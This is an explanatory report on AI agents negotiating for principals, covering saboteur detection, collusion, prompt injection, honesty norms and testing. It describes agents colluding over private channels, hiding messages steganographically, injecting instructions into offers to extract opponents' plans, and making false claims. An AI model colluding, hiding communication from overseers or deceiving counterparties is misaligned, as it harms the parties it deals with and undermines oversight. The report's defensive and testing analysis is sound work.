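All three scoring methods exposed the saboteur quickly. By the fifth game in the main setting, honest agents gave it the lowest score of the four other parties in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Over all 20 games, free-form scoring was the most accurate method for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about 98 per cent, and the least accurate for Grok 4.1 Fast, at 75 to 89 per cent. The rubric did best for Grok and worst for Gemini. The beta system came second for both and never fell below 89 per cent, so it is the safest choice for an untested model.

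Knowing who the saboteur was did not help much by itself. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement under free-form scoring with real scores. "Instructions" means the researchers also told the agents how to interpret the scores and use them in proposals and votes.

| What the honest agents had | Gemini, main setting | Gemini, second setting | Grok, main setting | Grok, second setting |
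|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Real scores, no instructions | 47.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Real scores and instructions | 47.0 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |
| Every score fixed at 0.5, and instructions | 41.5 | 31.0 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
| Random scores and instructions | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

Scores without instructions never produced a statistically significant improvement. With instructions, Grok's agreement rate rose by 23 points in the second setting, and the honest parties' average surplus rose by 45 per cent. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately under free-form scoring but gained less, and it gained nothing in the main setting.

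The last two rows are controls that test whether the instructions alone would have made the agents more willing to settle. Fixed scores mostly lowered agreement. Random scores changed it by between −3 and +10 points, and none of those changes was statistically significant. Some of Grok's 23-point gain may still have come from the instructions, since random scores raised its agreement by 10 points, but the real scores added another 13.

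To separate the quality of the scores from their use, Sarker and colleagues also gave the scores that Grok had formed without instructions to Grok agents that had them. In the second setting, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the scoring method. The original agents therefore had the information they needed but did not act on it.

#### Near misses

The saboteur could block a deal only if an honest party also voted "no". In about 90 per cent of the failed Gemini games with trust scores in the main setting, and in up to 48 per cent of the Grok ones, an honest party proposed a deal that suited all four honest parties, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8 per cent of cases that the saboteur's "no" made its own vote decisive.

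A program can do this reasoning for the model by counting a distrusted party's vote as a "no" in advance and alerting the voter that one more refusal will block the deal. Proposers can use the same assumption. With scores and instructions, 41 to 52 per cent of the proposals analysed were designed to pass without the distrusted party, compared with 0 to 13 per cent without scores.

Distrust can also do harm, because agents turned down good offers from parties they suspected. Under the rubric, most of the low scores that influenced Gemini's votes belonged to honest agents that bargained hard. Scores can also be too high. When the models chose their own criteria, they gave about three quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and at most 3.3 per cent to obstruction. A saboteur that sticks to its cover story can look consistent, and Grok's agents, without instructions,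 ended up giving the saboteur an average score of 0.62.

Both models are well below the strongest ones of late 2026. Better negotiators might notice when their vote is decisive, but a better saboteur would be harder to spot. Honest agents identified a saboteur running on Grok in 89 to 96 per cent of assessments and one running on Gemini in 97 to 99 per cent. The experiments had only one saboteur, and it had no instructions to adapt to the scoring. Trust scores do little under unanimity, because the saboteur's vote counts even if no one trusts it. The warehouse companies could respond only by finding another partner.

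### Side deals

Two parties can also agree in private to vote together. Under majority rule, B and C could settle on R before the talks, to A's disadvantage. Under unanimity, A and B could secretly agree to refuse S, which would leave C to choose between Q and no contract. That alliance would lead to Q, the contract with the highest product of surpluses, so private alliances are not always unfair. They do the most harm when a party relies on the others being independent, as when a buyer compares bids from three carriers whose agents have already agreed on a price.

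*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) notes that pricing programs trained by trial and error in simulated markets are known to develop collusive prices on their own. The researchers offered competing language models a secret channel, which they openly described as unfair to the others, to see whether the models would use it.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion among agents that were supposed to share a goal. The agents divided up work such as software repairs or hospital patient transfers, each choosing its own tasks after a discussion that all of them could read. In one test, the researchers opened a private channel between two agents without suggesting any use for it. Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to collude.

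The study measured collusion by comparing the group's result with the result when nobody colluded, and by having a language model judge the conversations. The two measures often disagreed. Some pairs planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". An auditor who reads only messages would mistake these for real collusion, and would miss a pair that colludes without writing anything suspicious.

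Private messages can also be innocent. The researchers reproduce one from a test in which the agents were not prompted to collude. In it, an agent tells another which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates. The channel gave the two agents an advantage in coordinating, but the message reads like ordinary teamwork. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports collusion among groups of Claude agents, along with sabotage and simple failures to coordinate.

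Agents often break secret deals. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), language models competed for the role of manager and could privately offer one another rewards for votes. Agents kept only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace from vote to reward. Claude and Qwen each offered about 19 deals per 100 turns, while GPT-4o offered 0.5, and Claude's deals were more likely to be honoured than Qwen's. Broken promises protect the parties outside the alliance, but designers should not rely on this, because two companies can sign a side contract with penalties that makes their agents' reliability irrelevant.

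Requiring agents to use a public channel helps, but they can still hide messages in ordinary text, a technique called *steganography*. Typed offers leave less room for this than free conversation, although even the choice of an opening offer can be a signal. Secret ballots, a defence borrowed from political elections, make votes hard to buy because the buyer cannot check how anyone voted. But the trust scores that exposed the saboteur relied on public votes, so secret ballots are the better choice only when bribery is a greater concern than obstruction.

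### Messages that carry hidden instructions

A language model receives its principal's orders and the other side's messages as text in the same stream, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In *prompt injection*, a party writes something that the other side's model may treat as an order, such as a fake system notice inside an offer. The party might try to make the model reveal its limits, accept the offer, or use one of its tools. In the MIT competition, the agent Inject+Voss used prompt injection to get opponents to list their planned offers.

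Models also give away information when no one is attacking them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. One agent, advertising for a bicycle, announced that it had up to $100 to spend. The disclosure did little harm because every agent had the same $100 budget, but a company's purchasing agent could do serious harm by revealing its budget this way.

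*Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to protect such information. A second model plays the opponent, reading each of the agent's replies and listing any private facts it could use against the principal. It may list only facts that the reply reveals, not guesses or common knowledge, and it uses them in its next message. The opponent is instructed to treat the agent's replies as quoted data and never to follow orders inside them. This makes an attack harder, but a clever message might still override the instruction.

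The more dependable defence is to keep the secret away from the model. Suppose a program holds A's walk-away value of 45 and calculates a target for each stage of the talks. The language model receives only the current target, say 60, and the contracts it may propose. Even if C's agent tricks the model into repeating everything it has been given, C's agent learns that A currently wants 60 but not that A would settle for 45. The program should also control the signing key, and the model should have no access to A's email or files during the talks.

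This does not prevent every loss. The model needs some idea of A's priorities to find good trades, and an attacker can extract them. A message could also lead the model to accept the worst contract the program allows. The designer can limit that damage by having the program decide on acceptances too, so that the model only writes explanations. Even then, an attacker can infer part of A's position from its offers.

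### How honest an agent should be

A principal wants its agent to protect secrets and press for good terms, but people disagree about whether it should also mislead the other side. Human negotiators commonly overstate their limits. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to others, but under an official comment, estimates of value and statements about what a client would settle for ordinarily do not count. Under that convention, C's lawyer could say that Q is unacceptable to C even if C would accept it, but not that C has another building on offer when it does not.

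Defenders of the convention argue that bluffing deceives nobody because both sides expect it, and that an agent that refuses to bluff puts its principal at a disadvantage. But an agent may deal with people who do not know the convention, and the same model may negotiate for thousands of principals, so its habits affect far more people than one lawyer's do. Honesty can also help the principal. If C really could not accept less than 52 and was known never to lie, it could tell the others so and spare everyone the search for a deal around Q, whereas they would have no reason to believe the same statement from an agent that bluffs.

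An honest agent can still keep secrets, but only if it does so consistently. If C's agent says "we cannot take Q" when that is true and declines to answer when it is false, the others will soon learn that its silence means C can take Q. To keep the secret, it has to decline the question every time, including when an answer would help its principal.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 takes the stricter side. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about the many practical questions this leaves open. According to the newspaper's sources, the company wants to understand how lawyers push a client's case while respecting that the outcome should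 be reasonable. It has considered having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company is also weighing how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper.

Anthropic's published experiments suggest that an agent's restraint does little harm to its principal's results, at least in friendly markets. In *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Colliander reports that half of the 201 agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were told to also help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku, to the stronger Opus improved results by about six times as much. In *Project Deal*,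 instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices. Being ruthless is different from lying, though, and colleagues swapping books have less to gain from deceit than companies negotiating a lease.

An agent's loyalty may depend more on what it knows about its client. The book agents ranked books after a five-minute chat with each person, and their order matched the person's own on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they served. According to Colliander, the researchers suggest that agents may need something like brokers' licensing exams, plus a test of whether they have understood their client.

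### What checks can reveal

A company can prove only some facts about its position. C can show the others its current storage contract and what it pays, but it cannot prove that the storage is worth 45 to it rather than 49, because that figure depends on its own plans and preferences. A protocol should therefore rely on documents for facts such as prices and dates, and assume that parties will slant everything else in their own favor.

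A signed record shows what each agent proposed and how it voted, but not why an agent refused or whether two principals spoke by telephone. Sarker and colleagues could count near misses because they had every party's private scores and the agents' private reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues could measure the damage from collusion because they had designed the tasks and knew the best result. Companies that negotiate with one another don't have this information.

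Principals may not notice when their agent gets them a bad result. *Project Deal* randomly assigned each person an Opus or Haiku agent in two of its four trial markets. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the two randomized markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A principal's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that its agent did a good job or that the other side played fair.

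The companies could deposit their agents' instructions and private logs with an auditor, who would open them only in a dispute. An instruction to invent a rival offer would be strong evidence of bad faith. The absence of one would be weaker evidence of good faith, because models sometimes make things up unprompted. In *Project Deal*, an agent arranging a day out with a dog apologised for a late reply and said it had been moving house. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person writing online.

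## Testing a negotiation system before relying on it

Principals are poor judges of how well their agents did, because they rarely know what other deals were possible. A tester can avoid this problem by inventing a case and setting every party's utilities and walk-away value, so that a program can list the possible deals and compare the agents' result with them.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to compute it |
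|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Deals signed, divided by the talks in which some deal beats every party's walk-away value |
| Refusal rate | Talks that end without a deal, divided by the talks in which no such deal exists |
| Loss-making deals | Deals that leave any party below its walk-away value, divided by all deals |
| Surplus by party | Each party's average surplus over all talks, with failed talks counted as zero |
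| Distance from the efficient set | Straight-line distance, in utilities, from the result to the nearest Pareto-efficient deal |
| Rounds used | Average number of rounds, and the value lost in them |
| Deals honoured | Deals that every party carried out, divided by deals signed |

A test needs to measure both how often an agent signs worthwhile deals and how often it refuses bad ones. Suppose a test has 100 negotiations, and a worthwhile deal exists in 80 of them. One agent signs in 76 of the 80 and also in 16 of the other 20, so it reaches agreement 92 per cent of the time. Another signs in 72 of the 80 and refuses all 20 bad cases, so it reaches agreement 72 per cent of the time. The second agent is better, because the first signed 16 contracts that it or another party should have refused.

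An average can hide a loss in the same way. Suppose three systems each negotiate the warehouse contract many times. The first always ends with Q, the second always ends with S, and the third, which uses majority rule, ends with R half the time and S the other half.

| | Always Q | Always S | Half R, half S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average surplus per company | 13.3 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
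| A's surplus | 15 | 5 | −2.5 |
| B's surplus | 20 | 3 | 19 |
| C's surplus | 5 | 40 | 25 |
| Total surplus, as a share of the largest possible | 83% | 100% | 86% |
| Distance from the efficient set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss-making deals | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The third system beats the first on average and total surplus, although A would have done better to keep its old storage. The distance measure does not show A's loss either, because R is efficient. It only separates deals from failed talks, which are 25.5 points from Q, the nearest contract. A tester should therefore report each party's surplus separately, along with the share of loss-making deals.

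Delay can change the ranking too. If the surplus shrinks by 10 per cent with each further round, S agreed in the third round is worth 38.9 in total, less than Q agreed in the first, which is worth 40. The last measure, deals honoured, requires a test that continues after the agents agree, as the Minecraft and Diplomacy experiments did.

### Building the tests

Changing A's walk-away value turns the warehouse case into three different tests. At 45, both Q and S suit all three companies. At 55 only Q does, and at 61 no contract does. An agent that signs whatever it is offered may pass the first test but will probably fail the others, while an agent that never signs anything passes the third.

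Many language models cannot both walk away when no deal is possible and reach a good deal when one exists. Before ranking models, *PieArena* had 232 of them negotiate with copies of themselves in a case with no possible deal. Only 149 walked away in all six attempts. Those 149 then negotiated a job offer for which good deals existed. Only 20 reached a deal in all six attempts with matching terms on both sides, no broken constraints and no party below its walk-away value.

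A model that signs an impossible deal in one of every ten negotiations has a 53 per cent chance of getting through six test negotiations without doing so. Catching this error at least once with 95 per cent probability takes 29 negotiations, or 299 if the model makes it once in a hundred. The number of runs should depend on how much one bad contract would cost.

Roles and speaking order need as much care. *PieArena* ranks models with a formula that separates their skill from both:

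expected share of the surplus for side 1 = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with x = skill of side 1 − skill of side 2 + role effect ± order effect

For a scenario in which a homeowner and a contractor haggle over one price, the researchers estimated a role effect of 0.477 and an order effect of −0.158 for speaking first. If two equally skilled models negotiated, the one with the better role would therefore get 65 per cent of the surplus if it spoke second and 58 per cent if it spoke first. A tester who always gave one model the better role would mistake that advantage for skill.

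Three agents can be assigned to three companies in six ways and can speak in six orders, which makes 36 combinations. Running each combination ten times takes 360 negotiations. Fast programs can do this easily, but it can be expensive with language models, so the tester can draw combinations at random instead. In the two-party equivalent, Bergemann and colleagues had every model play both buyer and seller against every other model.

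Groups should also include different agents, because copies of one agent share its habits and expectations. Some should include a saboteur, as in the games of Sarker and colleagues. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's results can change when it has rivals. They simulated a freight market in which each shipper bargains with every carrier at once, and an algorithm then decides which agreed deals go ahead. Nine kinds of program competed on each side.

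A tournament exposed faults in two versions of a carrier program that isolated tests would have missed. The first version had learned by trial and error in isolated negotiations. It beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them, it got a load in 16 per cent of negotiations, down from 62 per cent. The second version, trained against rivals, found a partner more than 91 per cent of the time in every condition. But on the shipper side it earned less than all eight competitors in two of the three conditions, because some of the figures it received in the tournament differed from those it had seen in training.

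The researchers also entered nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs, the models lost 32 by a statistically significant margin and won none. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the result does not carry over to the strongest ones. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, found a partner in only 2.5 per cent of negotiations because, running on the researchers' single graphics processor, it exceeded the 90-second limit for answers. A tester should count timeouts and badly formed messages separately from poor bargaining because they need different fixes.

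With many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance. If nine programs are equally good and a tester compares all 36 pairs at the usual 5 per cent level, about two pairs will seem to differ. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues used a stricter threshold to allow for this.

### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

Since 2010, researchers have had a shared test in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), whose organisers run the entries against one another in large tournaments. Anyone can then study the code. Earlier editions ran on Genius, the platform that Aydoğan and Festen used to compare protocols. Recent ones run on NegMAS, which accepts agents written in Python. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 850 participants over 16 editions, including 42 teams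 in 2025.

In the main league of 2025, one agent negotiated with several others in sequence, and its score depended on the combination of deals. In a job-hunting scenario, it kept only its best offer. In a purchasing scenario, it needed a total number of units, such as ten, from several sellers, so a good deal with one could spoil the next. To handle the huge number of combinations, one of the two joint winners searched a limited tree of possible futures, while the other ignored future deals and learned how fast to concede.

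In the Supply Chain Management League, which is closer to real business, each agent runs a factory, negotiates with suppliers and customers at the same time, and pays a penalty if it fails to deliver what it promised. An agent's profit therefore depends on both the terms of its deals and whether it honoured them. In 2025, for the second year running, the winners relied more on simple rules about costs and market conditions than on elaborate models of their opponents.

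The main league of 2026 rewarded deception. In ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), the organisers set this score for a two-party negotiation:

score = advantage + r/(r + r′)

The advantage is the agent's surplus as a share of the most it could have had. After the talks, r measures how well the agent has guessed its opponent's order of preferences, from 0 to 1, and r′ measures how well the opponent has guessed the agent's. If r is 0.8 and r′ is 0.4, the agent gets two thirds of the extra point. The agent can gain by guessing its opponent's preferences well or by making its own hard to guess.

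In another league, agents negotiate with people, and both sides exchange ordinary text alongside their offers. According to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), the league's first full edition had winners for both the agent's own gains and people's ratings of it. ANAC (2026) plans a new league for 2027 in which an agent and a person team up against a third party.

#### What winning does not show

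A winner in 2026 may not be the agent a company would want. An agent that gets 30 per cent of its possible surplus and 0.8 of the extra point scores 1.1, while one that gets 60 per cent and 0.4 scores 1.0 despite making much better deals.

Rankings also depend on which other agents take part. In ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025), the agent that finished third in the final had come eleventh of the twelve finalists in qualifying, and the agent that came second in qualifying did not reach the top three. Rankings depend on the scenarios too. The closing leaderboard in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) came from 25,600 negotiations, enough to make luck a small factor, but they covered only eight scenarios, and more runs of the same eight cannot show how an agent would do in a different one.

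The competition ranks agents mainly by average score, which hides risk. ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) covers a May trial of five agents. The top agent, a Boulware agent, averaged 5,075 points but scored zero in at least a quarter of its negotiations. The runner-up averaged 4,862 and never scored below 446. A company that signs one lease every ten years might reasonably choose the runner-up, because it has few chances to make up for a zero.

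Competition scenarios may be too easy to reveal much skill. A strategy called MiCRO offers deals in its own order of preference, without estimating the opponent's preferences, and moves to the next deal only if the other side has made as many different offers. It finished ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues adapted it to three parties and found that it beat the winners of 2015, 2017 and 2018. A company considering buying a sophisticated agent could first ask for a comparison with MiCRO.

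The recent editions offer little evidence about three-party contracts because the main leagues of 2025 and 2026 consisted of two-party negotiations. The 2026 rules also forbade agents to remember earlier encounters, so reputation had no effect.

### Language models against business students

*PieArena* compares language models with people on cases from negotiation courses at an American business school. The cases include job offers, a licence for an invention, and the sale of a property. The paper covers 167 negotiations involving students and more than 25,000 between language models. The 13 models in the final ranking include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released by the end of 2025.

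In one test, pairs of students negotiated a job offer covering several issues, and pairs of identical models did the same. The test measured each pair's total surplus as a share of the largest possible. The 23 student pairs averaged 87 per cent, compared with 96 for GPT-5, 80 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers then gave each model two private steps before every message, one to record the offers so far and infer what the other side wanted, and one to plan the next move. With these steps, Opus 4.5 rose to 90 per cent and Flash to 86, the strongest models gained little, and no model did significantly worse than the students.

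Two further tests set students directly against GPT-5:

| | Property sale, one price | Job offer, several issues |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations analysed | 68 | 40 |
| Student's role | Always the seller | Recruiter or candidate, at random |
| Average share for the student | 39.7% | 53.8% |
| Average share for GPT-5 | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| Is the difference statistically significant? | Yes | No |

The property result is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because the students were always sellers. In the homeowner's haggle, the better role alone was worth about 62 per cent between equal models, before any effect of speaking order. In the job offer, where the researchers randomised the roles, the students did as well as GPT-5. The students had also just had lessons on that kind of negotiation. With 40 negotiations, the test could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

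The transcripts show problems that don't appear in a ranking by surplus. GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its own final deal only 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for GPT-5.2. But 97.8 per cent of GPT-4.1's deals met its walk-away value, probably because most left a wide margin. A test needs some tight cases, such as S for B, to expose bad arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the required format for the final contract only 68 per cent of the time. It often failed by adding an explanation to otherwise correct terms, and a strict program might have treated the misformatted deals as unsigned.

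Another language model read the transcripts and counted false factual claims. Gemini 3 Pro made about 40 per 100 messages and Grok 4 about 11. In negotiations with several issues, the side that lied more tended to get a slightly larger share, as did the side with the worse reputation score. A typical difference between the two sides in either measure went with a gain of just under two percentage points. These are correlations, and the model that counted the claims may have made mistakes, but a tester who ranks agents only by surplus may choose a dishonest one.

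All the cases have two parties and fixed payoffs, and all the students came from one school. *PieArena* therefore shows that good language models can negotiate about as well as trained people over a price or a job. It does not test alliances or vetoes.

### A market with real goods

In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents negotiated for real people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees from the company's San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then posted offers in a Slack channel, where a program gave them turns at random. The agents bargained in ordinary language without a formal protocol, and no human could step in or approve a deal.

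Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and the other two mixed it at random with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants carried out the deals from only one market, and they did not know which until they filled in a survey. In that market, which used only Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

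The same people offered the same things in all four markets, so the researchers could compare the models item by item. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was. The table compares the effect of having the stronger model with the effect of telling an agent to bargain hard.

| | Opus instead of Haiku | Instructions to bargain hard |
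|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (not significant) | +5.2 points (not significant) |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | +$0.95, allowing for asking prices (not significant) |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | +$0.56 (not significant) |

People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The instructions mattered much less than the model. Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, found clear differences between warm and dominant instructions. But Anthropic did not assign the instructions in its test at random, and a test of that size could miss a small effect.

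People with the weaker agent hardly seemed to notice, and their satisfaction was not significantly lower. Those who had tried both models preferred their Opus results by only 17 to 11. If the two models had been equally good, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about a third of the time. The survey is too small to rule out that people noticed a difference, but it shows that any awareness was faint.

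The prices measure only how the agents divided the gains, because a higher price helps the seller by the same amount that it hurts the buyer. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. Prices also do not show whether people got what they wanted. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

The setting was unusually friendly. The participants were volunteers who worked together and were spending money their employer had given them, and one told Claude it was important to seem nice. Anthropic points out that it did not make the market especially competitive and that agents trading for companies may have very different incentives. Unlike the warehouse companies, an agent that failed to agree with one colleague could try another.

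### Warning signs in the logs

A designer cannot tell from a poor score where a negotiation went wrong. That requires a log of every typed move with its time and, in tests, what each offer was worth to each party. A program can search the log for most of the signs below. Any of them can occur once by chance, but one that recurs, or appears mainly in one role, deserves attention.

| Sign in the log | Phase | What to check |
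|---|---|---|
| Offers leave an issue open or exceed the agent's authority | Proposal | The limits that a program should enforce before sending |
| The opening offer stays the same when the tester changes the walk-away value | Proposal | Whether the agent uses its alternative at all |
| Rivals' offers settle just above the agent's walk-away value | Proposal | Messages that gave away a limit |
| One agent makes most of the new offers while another repeats its own | Counter-proposal | The rule that ties concessions to the others' concessions |
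| The same few offers keep coming back | Counter-proposal | What counts as a concession, and the deadline |
| A party ends up below its walk-away value | Acceptance | The utility calculation and the check outside the model |
| An agent refuses an offer and later accepts a worse one | Acceptance | Whether its cut-off was too high for the offers left |
| Failed talks contain an offer that suited everyone | Acceptance | Who rejected it, and whether that vote was decisive |
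| Most deals come on the last possible turns | Acceptance | Who makes the last useful offer, and how often that party gains |
| The parties' copies of the final contract differ | Commitment | Whether they signed a hash of the full text |
| A payment or notice letter goes out before the last signature | Commitment | The agent's access to outside tools |
| A party withdraws whenever a better alternative appears | Commitment | The size of the withdrawal penalty |
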